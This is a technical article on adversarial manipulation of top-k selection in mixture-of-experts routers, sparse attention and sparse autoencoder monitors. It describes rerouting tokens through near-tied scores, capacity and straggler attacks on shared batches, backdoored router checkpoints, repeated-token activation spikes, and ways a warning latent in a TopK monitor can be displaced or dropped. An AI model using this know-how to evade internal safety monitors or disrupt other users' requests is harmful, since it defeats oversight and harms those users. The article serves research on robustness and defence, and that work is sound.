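# Adversarial manipulation of top-k selection in expert routers, sparse attention and feature monitors

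## How models and monitors select a few items from many

Top-k selection scores many candidates and keeps only the k with the highest scores. Large AI models rely on it to save computation. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and updates that list in each of dozens of layers. Running every part of a very large model on every token would take too much computation, so many designs add a fast scoring step that picks which parts to run. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, that step picks which of a layer's sub-networks will process a token. In top-k attention, it picks which earlier tokens the model will draw information from. Researchers who monitor models from the inside often use the same operation to reduce a hidden state to a few dozen readable features.

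The scores depend on the input, which often comes from an untrusted source. Someone who can shift the scores may be able to change which sub-networks handle a request, which parts of a document the model attends to, or which features a monitor reports. How hard this is depends a good deal on the selection mechanism.

### What happens at the cutoff

Top-k selection passes on the k items with the highest scores, and the rest contribute nothing. The gap between the k-th highest score and the next one down is called the margin, written γ. Most operations in a neural network are continuous, meaning that a slight change in the input causes a slight change in the output. Top-k selection is discontinuous because, when γ is close to zero, a tiny change in the scores can swap the two items on either side of the cutoff, and everything downstream then works with a different item.

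Away from a tie, small changes to the scores don't change which items are kept. If γ is the gap between the lowest kept score and the highest rejected score, the kept set stays the same whenever every score moves by less than γ/2, because the two scores together can't move far enough to close the gap. *ReMoE* (2026) proves this for the probabilities an MoE router produces, and *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) proves it for the raw scores. A much larger change also leaves the set the same if it moves all the scores by the same amount, since the set changes only when a rejected score overtakes a kept one.

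Small numerical differences can flip near-tied routing decisions even without an attack. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compares training runs of an MoE model that initially differed by little more than rounding errors. Early in training, the routing decisions that differed between runs were almost exactly those with the smallest margins. At step 16, unchanged decisions had a median margin 380 to 700 times as large as flipped ones did. Flips were also 65 to 130 times more common among the tenth of decisions closest to a tie than among all the others.

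*Admissible Perturbations in Piecewise-Smooth Computation* (2026) describes one case in which two experts' scores were two units in the last place apart, which is two of the smallest steps that the 32-bit number format can represent at that size. An adjustment to the model swapped the two experts, and the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output had drifted from a reference, rose from about 2 × 10⁻¹² to about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Forcing the same swap in the unadjusted model reproduced the jump. The final drift is still small in absolute terms, but one change of expert increased it by a factor of more than a hundred million.

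### One token through a mixture-of-experts layer

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a router, a small learned function that scores every expert for every token. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, write the layer in three steps. The router multiplies the token's hidden state x by a learned matrix W to get one score per expert:

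h(x) = W · x

A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

The layer then runs only the k experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs in proportion:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Models differ in the details of the second step. A common variant, which *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) uses, applies the softmax only to the k chosen scores, so the weights of the experts that run add up to one. The example below uses this variant.

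Take a layer with eight experts and k = 2, and suppose that the router gives one token these scores:

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The router selects experts 2 and 4. The softmax over their scores, 2.0 and 1.1, gives weights of 0.71 and 0.29, so the layer outputs 0.71 · E₂(x) + 0.29 · E₄(x) and doesn't run the other six experts. The margin is 0.1, the gap between expert 4's score of 1.1 and expert 5's score of 1.0. If expert 4's score drops by 0.04 and expert 5's rises by 0.04, the router still selects expert 4. If each score moves by 0.06 instead, expert 5 replaces expert 4, and the output becomes 0.72 · E₂(x) + 0.28 · E₅(x). The weights barely change, but a different sub-network now supplies more than a quarter of the result. Expert 2 stays selected in both cases because its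 score of 2.0 is well above the others.

The altered output feeds into the next layer's router, so one swap can cause others. *Admissible Perturbations in Piecewise-Smooth Computation* describes a second case, in which two versions of a model chose different sets of experts at 13 of 336 router sites. Restoring a single expert at one site, where the original model had an exact tie, made the choices match at all the others. DeepSeek (2025) reports the same problem in its deployed models. Its training and serving software could send identical inputs to different experts, partly because the two programs differ and partly because the weights had changed in between. It now records which experts the model uses while generating text and uses the same ones in training, which it found crucial for stable reinforcement learning.

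Mixtral, an early open-weight MoE model, has eight experts per layer and runs two of them for each token. Current models choose from many more. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) lists gpt-oss-120b with 4 of 128, Qwen3-235B with 8 of 128, and Kimi K2 with 8 of 384. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses about 33 billion of them for each token.

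Experts mostly don't specialize in a single subject or language, such as medicine or French. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 internal features that best predict when a given expert runs and grouped them by meaning. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, each expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with one for a specialist and about 17 for a random assignment. An attacker therefore can't assume that writing about a particular topic will activate a particular expert.

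### Token-choice and expert-choice routing

The router's scores for a batch (the inputs that a server processes together) form a table with one row per token and one column per expert. Token-choice routing, the scheme in the example above, takes the k highest scores in each row. Every token therefore gets exactly k experts, but an expert may get almost no tokens or nearly all of them.

In expert-choice routing, each expert takes the c tokens that score highest for it. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that with N tokens and E experts, setting c = kN/E makes the total work equal to that of token-choice routing with the same k. Every expert therefore has the same load, but the number of experts per token varies. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) documents that several experts commonly select the same token while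 other tokens get none.

Plain token-choice routing selects experts for each token independently of the other tokens in the batch. In expert-choice routing, each expert has a limited number of places, so whether it selects a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. This matters for security because a batch on a shared server may contain tokens from several users, and one user's tokens could affect how another's are routed.

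Token-choice routing is still the standard for models that generate text from left to right. According to Li, allocating tokens jointly across a batch, as expert-choice routing does, suits these models poorly because they generate one token at a time, and most of the tokens to be allocated do not exist yet. Diffusion language models avoid this problem because they refine a whole passage at once, and some now use expert-choice routing.

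### Keeping the load even

Without intervention, a router in training tends to collapse, sending most tokens to a few experts. Those experts learn faster as a result, so the router sends them even more. Developers have two main ways to prevent this.

The older one is an auxiliary loss, a penalty added to the quantity that training tries to minimise. For N experts, Fedus and colleagues use

loss = α · N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

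where fᵢ is the share of the batch's tokens that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gave to expert i, and α is a small constant (they settled on 0.01). With a perfectly even spread the expression equals α. If all the tokens go to one of eight experts with full confidence, it equals 8α. Training can't adjust fᵢ directly, because counting winners is exactly the kind of discontinuous step described above, but it can adjust Pᵢ, and it lowers the probabilities of experts that are already busy. The penalty competes with the main goal of predicting text well, so a large α costs quality.

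DeepSeek (2024) balanced the load in DeepSeek-V3 mostly by giving each expert a bias bᵢ. The router adds this bias to the expert's score when it ranks the candidates but ignores it when it computes the weights. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises that of every underloaded one. In the example above, a bias of 0.2 on a neglected expert 5 would rank it above expert 4, but its weight would still come from its original score of 1.0. DeepSeek also kept a very small auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

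Both methods act only during training, when the loss is used to adjust the weights and DeepSeek's biases are updated. The resulting balance is an average over the training text, with no guarantee for any particular request. If someone sends a text whose tokens all score highest for the same two experts, the loss does nothing to spread them out.

Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM*, note that models trained with balancing losses or biases still show marked imbalance in expert use on ordinary traffic, because the text users send differs from the training text. The imbalance may be worse in newer models. *PROBE* (2026) describes a trend towards relaxing the balancing constraints so that experts can specialise more.

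One control does operate while a model is serving users, if the operator switches it on. Expert capacity is a limit on how many tokens of a batch one expert will process. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give it as

capacity = k · C · (tokens in the batch) / (number of experts), rounded

where C is the slack, the room left for imbalance. With 96 tokens, eight experts and k = 2, an even spread would give each expert 24 tokens, and a slack of 1.25 raises the limit to 30. When a thirty-first token arrives, some systems send it to another expert, and others drop it. A dropped token does not vanish from the text. The expert skips it, and its hidden state travels on to the next layer through the residual connection, the path that carries each layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. It simply misses that expert's contribution. Fedus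 and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped in training, where the auxiliary loss keeps the numbers even.

Capacity limits make tokens compete for experts, which token-choice routing otherwise avoids. In the common scheme that Hayes and colleagues describe, the software assigns tokens in batch order, handling all first choices before second choices. Popular experts fill up before the software reaches tokens late in the batch. Some models are not exposed to this problem. The default version of Mixtral sets no limit, and DeepSeek states that DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens during training or inference.

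### Why the busiest GPU sets the pace

A large MoE model does not fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so expert parallelism spreads each layer's experts over several GPUs. Each token's hidden state goes to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts. The results must return before the next layer can start, so the whole group waits for the GPU with the most work, called the straggler.

Suppose that four GPUs receive 10, 10, 10 and 30 tokens. The average load is 15 and the maximum is 30, so the group is idle for half of its reserved time. Li, Wang and So (2026) measured this ratio of average to maximum load in *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving*, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 128 experts per layer. Without balancing, the ratio was 0.42 on 16 GPUs and 0.24 on 64, so about three quarters of the GPU time in the expert stage was wasted at the larger size.

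Operators even out the load by placing copies of popular experts on several GPUs and periodically revising the placement. Moving an expert means copying its weights between machines, so revisions come minutes apart, while the load shifts with every token the model generates. When Li and colleagues computed the best division of tokens between copies for one generation step and reused it for just one more, they lost 62 to 92% of the benefit. Their method recomputes the division at every step.

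Averages also hide bursts. In one layer of Llama-4 Scout, Wawdhane and colleagues found experts that were mostly idle but became very busy at the same time. If two of them had shared a GPU in a four-GPU system, that GPU would have received more than half of all tokens in a tenth of the steps, more than twice its even share. This clustering came from normal use. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes an adversarial version, in which tokens concentrated on experts that share a GPU leave the other GPUs idle and raise the delay for the whole service.

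### Selecting earlier tokens

Attention lets each token use information from the tokens before it. Ordinary attention compares the current token's query with the representation of every earlier token in the model's key-value cache, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Top-k attention reduces this computation by reading only the k earlier tokens that score highest. To find them with little computation, DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a small scoring module, called an indexer, to rate every earlier token for the current query. In the design that DeepSeek describes, the main attention then reads only the top 2,048. The model can handle texts of 128,000 tokens, so at the end of a text that long, each query reads less than 2% of the earlier tokens. A token outside the selection has no direct influence on that query at that layer, even if full attention would have given it a high weight.

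### Sparse autoencoders and their three rules

The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything to a human reader, because a model packs many more concepts into the state than it has entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to unpack it. The encoder turns the hidden state x into a much longer list f of features, called latents, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from the few that are active. In the notation of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*:

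f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x. If it goes well, many latents respond to something recognisable, and a monitor can watch the important ones, such as a latent that responds to requests for harmful instructions. The function σ determines which latents stay active, and it has three common forms.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, uses TopK, which keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, learned in training and fixed afterwards. Values above the threshold pass unchanged, and the rest become zero. During training, BatchTopK keeps the n · k largest values across a batch of n samples, so a complicated sample can use more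 than k latents and a simple one fewer. Bussmann and colleagues saw the number of latents per sample range from one to more than 80.

During training, a BatchTopK autoencoder keeps the largest activations across a whole batch. If it did this after training, one person's reading would depend on another's input. In use, it instead applies a single threshold, estimated from the smallest activations kept in training batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says these models switch to a threshold because an input's active latents should not depend on the rest of the batch.

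The choice of rule matters for a monitor because, under TopK, whether a latent stays on depends on the values of the other latents. Suppose that k = 2 and a warning latent has the value 0.9. It stays on if the next-largest values are 0.8 and 0.7. If two unrelated latents rise to 1.0 and 1.2, TopK removes the warning from the output even though the warning latent's own value has not changed. Under a fixed threshold of 0.5, it would stay on in both cases, and an attacker would have to push its value below 0.5 to turn it off. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o with TopK and k = 64. Researchers at OpenAI replaced TopK with a shared threshold before using the autoencoder for monitoring, so that they could compute each latent independently.

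Latents close to the cutoff often switch off when a text is reworded. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rephrased texts without changing their meaning and checked which latents of a TopK autoencoder on GPT-2, a small older model, stayed active. Of the latents nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Some dropped out without being displaced by higher-scoring latents, since a latent also switches off when its own score falls to zero or below. Raising k, the number of latents kept, from 32 to 128 lowered the average chance that a rare latent survived rephrasing from 65% to 50%, because it moved the cutoff down to where scores lie close together.

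### What an attacker can reach

The weakest attacker can only send inputs, by typing a prompt, uploading an image or planting text in a document that a model will later read, and sees at most the model's reply. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the realistic way to test monitors because changing a model's input is far easier than changing its internal state. But they search for effective inputs using gradients, which show how each possible change would affect the scores. Computing these gradients requires a copy of the model.

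A second type of attacker submits inputs that are processed in the same batch as a victim's. Sharing a batch matters only if tokens from different inputs compete, as they do under expert-choice routing or a capacity limit, or if the inputs share hardware that one of them can overload. Getting into the victim's batch is also an obstacle. Hayes and colleagues assume in their experiments that the attacker can always do this and can also control the order of the inputs, which are strong assumptions for a busy commercial service.

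An attacker who can read the weights can compute every router score and margin for a candidate input before sending it. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, so an attacker who only sends inputs to a service built on one may have this knowledge too. Attackers can also combine access to the weights with other abilities. The attack in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) requires both a place in the victim's batch and a local copy of the model, on which the attacker does most of the computation.

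The last attacker publishes a modified checkpoint (a saved set of weights) for others to download. This attacker can alter the router itself, and so doesn't need to search for a near-tie to exploit. The change can create a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until an input contains a particular trigger. The attack doesn't require access to anyone's server, but people have to trust the download and the trigger has to reach the model.

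## When a large activation wins selection

An attacker who controls only the input may still be able to make some activation inside the model unusually large. Whether that is enough to win a place in a top-k selection depends on which items are competing.

Most selection scores are inner products. A router multiplies a token's hidden state x by a vector w that belongs to one expert, and attention multiplies a query by a key. Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, define token-choice and expert-choice routing with the same product of w and x. The two schemes differ in whether the comparison runs across experts or across tokens. An inner product has three factors:

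score = |w| · |x| · cos θ

Here |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. Multiplying every competitor's score by the same positive factor doesn't change their order. Experts competing for one token share |x|, so lengthening the token's vector favours none of them. When tokens compete for one expert, each has its own |x|, so a token with a longer vector can win.

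The worked results below are derived from this formula and the definitions of the selection rules, not measured in an attack.

### Experts competing for one token

Suppose a linear router without a bias gives three experts logits (raw scores) of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and k = 2. The router selects the first two experts, and a softmax over their logits gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If the hidden state triples in length but keeps its direction, the logits become 6.0, 4.5 and 1.5. The router selects the same two experts but shifts weight toward the first, giving 0.82 and 0.18. The margin between the second and third logits also triples, from 1.0 to 3.0, so a change of fixed size in the logits is less likely to change which experts are selected.

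A selection bias breaks this result, because the bias does not grow with the token. DeepSeek's load balancing adds such a bias to each expert's score before ranking. Suppose that the router first turns each logit h into a score between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ʰ), and that two experts have logits of 1.0 and 0.8 and biases of 0 and 0.03:

| Length of the token | First expert | Second expert | Winner |
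|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.731 | 0.690 + 0.030 = 0.720 | First |
| Four times as long | 0.982 | 0.961 + 0.030 = 0.991 | Second |

The sigmoid flattens out at high values, so the gap between the two unbiased scores shrinks from 0.041 to 0.021, which is less than the bias. Halving the token's length also causes the second expert to be selected, because the gap falls to 0.024. The first expert wins only while the token is between about 0.65 and 3.4 times its original length. If the router added its biases to the raw logits instead, a longer token would make the biases matter less. In both versions, length affects which expert is selected only when the gap between their scores is about as small as the gap between their biases.

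The length of the router vector w can also differ between experts. An expert whose vector is twice as long as another's needs only half the cosine with the input to get the same score. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, confirmed that the router vectors in their models had comparable lengths. But Chowdhury and colleagues prove for a simplified two-layer model that router vectors grow more during training for experts that learn common features than for experts that learn rare ones. An attacker can set these lengths freely by editing a checkpoint but cannot change them by sending inputs.

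### Tokens competing for one expert, and keys for one query

In expert-choice routing, scaling up one token's hidden state can push another token out of an expert's selection. For example, a layer might have two experts and apply a softmax to each token's logits before comparing tokens. A token with logits (0.5, 0) scores 0.62 for the first expert, which selects a token that scores 0.73 instead. If the first token's hidden state is made four times as long, its logits become (2, 0), its score rises to 0.88, and it displaces the other token. The displaced token's hidden state has not changed, and that token may come from another user's text, as in attacks on shared expert capacity.

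Length does not always help a token. The longer token's score for the second expert falls from 0.38 to 0.12, because softmax scores add up to one. If tokens are ranked by raw inner products instead, lengthening a token raises its positive scores and lowers its negative ones. Under token-choice routing with a capacity limit that fills in batch order, length gives a token no priority, because the software doesn't compare tokens by score.

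Attention follows the same pattern. A longer query scales every key's score by the same factor, so the keys' order doesn't change. A longer key gets a higher score for any query where its score is already positive. Suppose three earlier tokens score 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for a query, and k = 2. If the third key becomes four times as long, its score rises to 1.6 and it displaces the second. If the same key scored −0.4 for another query, its score would drop to −1.6. To be selected for many different queries, a long key must also point in a direction that gives it positive scores for those queries.

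### Latents competing in a sparse autoencoder

For a TopK autoencoder without biases, scaling the hidden state multiplies every latent's value by the same number, so the same k latents stay on. With encoder biases, as with a router bias, scaling the hidden state can change the selection because the biases don't scale with it. Suppose two latents get 0.6 and 0.5 from the hidden state and have biases of 0 and 0.2. The second leads by 0.7 to 0.6, but tripling the hidden state puts the first ahead by 1.8 to 1.7.

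A JumpReLU autoencoder compares each latent with a fixed threshold, so scaling the hidden state can turn latents on or off. With a threshold of 0.5, doubling the hidden state raises a latent from 0.3 to 0.6 and turns it on. Halving the hidden state, without changing its direction, lowers a warning latent from 0.9 to 0.45 and turns it off, whereas a bias-free TopK monitor would keep it on.

BatchTopK makes tokens compete during training. Suppose a batch holds two tokens and k = 2, so the autoencoder keeps the four largest values in the batch. One token has latents at 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, and the other at 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9, so each keeps two. If the second token's activation vector triples in length, its latents rise to 5.4, 3.6 and 2.7. It then keeps all three, and the first token keeps only one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule. The longer vector may still switch on extra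 latents for its own token, but it no longer removes the other token's latents.

### What RMSNorm removes

These results treat a token's length as something that can vary freely. In most current language models it can't, at the point where the router or the attention layer reads the token. In the Mixtral-style design used by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, RMSNorm comes before every attention layer and every MoE layer. It divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write it for a hidden state h with d entries as

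RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / |h|

leaving out a learned scale for each entry, which they absorb into the next layer's weights. The result always has length √d. A token that is four times as long as before comes out exactly the same, so the expert-choice score of 0.88 in the example above goes back to 0.62.

One outlier entry is different from overall length, because it changes the vector's direction. The table shows what RMSNorm does to a vector of four entries when the first one grows and the others stay at 1:

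| First entry before | First entry after | Each other entry after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 1.99 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 0.01 |

After RMSNorm, no entry can exceed √d, which is 2 for a four-entry vector. As the outlier approaches that limit, the other entries shrink towards zero. Suppose expert A's router vector has a weight of 0.2 on the first entry and zero elsewhere, and expert B's has zero on the first entry and 0.3 on each of the others. For the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), B wins by 0.9 to 0.2. For (20, 1, 1, 1), A wins by 0.40 to 0.09 after normalization. RMSNorm doesn't prevent this swap because it divides every expert's score for a token by the same number, which never changes their order in a router without biases.

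An outlier to which the router gives no weight can still affect selection if there is a selection bias. In this example, the logit gap between two experts whose router weights cover only the other three entries shrinks about tenfold. A bias that was too small to determine which of them is selected may now be large enough.

RMSNorm prevents a token from winning selection just because its hidden state is a long vector. It only partly protects selection between keys, because the model multiplies the normalised state by a matrix to compute each key, and that matrix may stretch some directions more than others. A sparse autoencoder that reads the hidden state before normalisation gets no protection unless its developers rescale the input.

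### Routers that select by activation norm

A few experimental designs select by magnitude. *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) removes the router. Each expert multiplies the token by its own small matrix, the layer ranks the experts by the norm of the result, and the top k finish the computation. The reasoning is that an expert suited to a token responds to it strongly.

The researchers first tried the idea on trained models by removing the routers and ranking experts by the size of their internal activations. Mixtral kept about 95% of its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when they measured activations at the best point in the network. Phi-3.5-MoE kept less than half. Activation size therefore carries some information about which experts are useful even in models that weren't trained to select by it, but the amount varies widely between models.

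When a model selects each token's experts by activation norm, scaling the token's vector multiplies every expert's norm by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Scale can matter when tokens compete for experts, as in the expert-choice version that Lv, Xie and colleagues also trained. If the experts in such a model ranked tokens by raw norm, a token with a longer vector would gain at every expert, because norms are never negative, so scaling up a token never lowers its score. But these models apply RMSNorm first, which removes the advantage of overall length.

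Liu and colleagues go further and drop top-k selection. Each expert computes its own norm and runs when the norm exceeds a learned bias by at least a set threshold. Suppose the bias and threshold add up to 0.7 for each of three experts, whose norms for a token are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Only the first expert runs. If the token's vector doubles in length, two run, and if it doubles again, all three do. Without normalisation, a token with a larger vector would therefore also take more compute to process. A simpler alternative that the paper describes runs every expert whose linear score is above zero. Scaling up the vector can't change the sign of a score, so the same experts run and only their outputs get larger.

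Few deployed services are likely to use these designs yet. The models of Liu and colleagues have at most 0.8 billion parameters, and those of Lv, Xie and colleagues have at most 4 billion. In a later comparison at 3 billion parameters, Lv, Ma and colleagues found that the router-free design needed 1.6 times as many training hours and 1.3 times as much memory as an ordinary MoE model. At 15 billion parameters, it was too expensive for them to train.

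### Activations that are massive without an attack

Language models produce some extremely large hidden-state entries on ordinary text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry that exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median entry. The largest was 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median was 0.2, and 7,100 in Mixtral. There are often fewer than ten massive activations among tens of millions of entries, and they consistently occupy the same few positions in a given model's hidden state.

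The values of massive activations barely depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Fixing the massive activations at their average values left the model's accuracy on five tasks unchanged at 69%, but setting the same few entries to zero reduced it to 37%. Massive activations therefore behave like constants stored in the hidden states, and the model relies on them heavily.

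RMSNorm makes tokens with massive activations nearly identical to one another. LLaMA2-7B's hidden state has 4,096 entries, so no entry can exceed 64 after normalisation. By the formula above, the two massive entries become about 55 and −33, while a typical entry of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed the effect by comparing different tokens with massive activations, whose hidden states pointed in varied directions before the spike appeared and in nearly the same direction afterwards. A linear router should therefore give all such tokens nearly the same scores, whatever words they came from.

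An attacker would want to know what triggers a massive activation. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced it to a single entry, measured after RMSNorm. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is entry 894 of the input to an early feed-forward network. In one example, the entry had a value of 8.8 in the first token, where every other entry was below 2, and the network then produced massive activations. Across the tests, massive activations reached about 400.

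To test the cause, the researchers fed the network random vectors and moved the largest value in each to entry 894. This produced massive activations, but moving the same value to entry 0 or entry 1742 did not, so the outlier's position mattered as well as its size. The researchers wrote these vectors directly into the network, which a person typing a prompt can't do. The experiment also tested a feed-forward network rather than top-k selection, so it supports the idea that an outlier can survive normalisation and control the next step but doesn't measure captured selections.

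### Super experts

In MoE models, a few experts create the massive activations. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, call them super experts. An expert qualified if it was in a layer where massive activations form and its largest output value was in the top 0.5% for the model and above a tenth of the model's maximum. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts among its 6,144 experts, DeepSeek-R1 has ten among 15,677, and Mixtral has one among 256. The same experts qualified on web text, mathematics problems and code, and post-training didn't change which experts qualified.

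Removing DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts cut its average score on five reasoning and coding benchmarks from 75.6% to 1.8%, while removing ten random experts left it at 75.5%. Without its super experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 69.4% to 4.0% in its reasoning mode and answered mathematics problems by repeating itself until it reached its output limit.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gives the first token of a text exceptionally high scores for the super experts, while it spreads its scores for most other tokens more evenly. The massive activation then builds up over three layers, each with one super expert. The router in the first of those layers makes its choice before the massive activation exists, so the activation results from that choice and can't have caused it. It might influence the choices in the next two layers, where it is already partly formed, but Su and colleagues didn't separate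 its effect on those routers from that of the rest of the hidden state.

Deleting these experts leaves a model close to useless, which makes them look like an attractive target. The evidence does not cover inputs that steer the first token away from them, and the high scores suggest a wide margin that would make such steering difficult.

### Large activations and attention

Tokens with massive activations, or spike tokens, usually become attention sinks, which receive a disproportionate share of attention regardless of their meaning. They seem to attract this attention because their keys align with other tokens' queries, rather than because their activations are large. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that most scores between ordinary tokens were negative, so the spike tokens' keys collected most of the attention with scores that were only slightly positive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found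 that in the parts of the model where sinks form, queries from ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike tokens' keys than to other keys.

They also trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation schemes, which separates activation size from attention more directly. The sink ratio in the table measures how strongly attention concentrates on sink tokens, and lower perplexity means better text prediction.

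| Normalisation | Largest activations | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Before and after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Before and after, with the input step limited to queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Element by element (DynamicTanh) | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The model with the strongest sinks had activations 25 times smaller than the standard one. Larger activations didn't strengthen the sinks either. When the researchers switched off weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, the largest activations tripled to about 12,300 and the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. An attacker who wants a key to win therefore needs the right direction, and size alone may add little. The table also shows that developers can shrink massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. All of these models use full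 attention, so the results don't show how often a spike token would survive a top-k cutoff.

### Whether large activations make a model harder to attack

Massive activations may protect a model against some attacks. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, attacked several small models with tiny changes chosen to alter their predictions. They then set the largest activations to zero and repeated the attacks. Consistency in the table is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were originally correct.

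| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Unchanged | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| | Top 4 activations zeroed | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| | Random 4 zeroed | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| ViT Tiny (images) | Unchanged | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| | Top 4 activations zeroed | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| | Random 4 zeroed | 71.7% | 38.8% |

Their explanation is that a large activation moves the hidden state away from the boundaries in input space where each neuron switches on or off. A small change that crosses many of these boundaries can alter the output a great deal. Zeroing the largest activations in the GPT model nearly quadrupled the number of boundaries close to a typical input.

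The drop in accuracy makes the result harder to interpret. Zeroing the activations made the GPT model lose more than half of its correct predictions, and a damaged model may give unstable answers for reasons unrelated to boundaries. The researchers used consistency because it doesn't depend on the original prediction being right, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Their proof covers only networks without attention or normalisation. The attacks changed image pixels or the numerical representations of tokens, which gives the attacker finer control than choosing words does.

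None of the models in the table has a router, but the same geometry applies to routers. The boundary between two experts is the set of hidden states for which their scores tie. A large activation in an entry that the two experts weight differently moves the token away from that boundary, so the token becomes harder to reroute with a small change. This is again a derivation, and it suggests that an attacker choosing which tokens to reroute may do better with ordinary tokens than with those that carry massive activations.

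### Producing a large activation with text

An attacker who sends text chooses tokens from a fixed vocabulary and cannot directly set any entry of a hidden state, but the choice of tokens can influence where a massive activation appears. The most reliable place is the start of the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary of seven models in first position, and in each model more than 98% of them developed massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same transformation to it in every prompt. Massive activations can also appear at full stops and line breaks in some models, and at words such as "and" and "of" in Mixtral. Their values are nearly constant, so choosing where they appear gives an attacker little control over their size or direction.

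In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that when one token repeats enough times, the later copies develop hidden states with norms about as large as the first token's. Attention outputs a weighted average of the tokens it reads. If nearly all of those tokens are identical, the average is almost the same as for a single token, so the early layers process each copy as if it began the text. The effect took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2 and 4,000 in LLaMA-3-8B, and some tokens didn't produce it at all. The repeated tokens then drew about as much attention as a normal first token, and the models began producing unrelated text.

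Yona and colleagues showed that repeated tokens in plain input text can produce extreme activations and capture attention. They didn't test whether the tokens can also capture a top-k selection, because their models were dense, with no experts to choose between, and used full attention. If a top-k layer scored the repeated tokens just as highly, each could take one of the k places and push out a token that the model needs. The studies of massive activations, super experts and norm-based routing also didn't measure whether an attacker can win a place in a top-k selection by making an activation larger.

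Filtering out long repetitions is only a partial defence. Yona and colleagues found groups of different tokens that the first attention layer of LLaMA-2 handles alike, and mixing tokens from one group also produced hidden states with large norms. Their patch takes the neuron that adds the large values and holds it at its level for an ordinary token, for every token after the first. This stopped the divergence in their examples, and scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points in the three models they checked.

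## Attacks between users who share a batch

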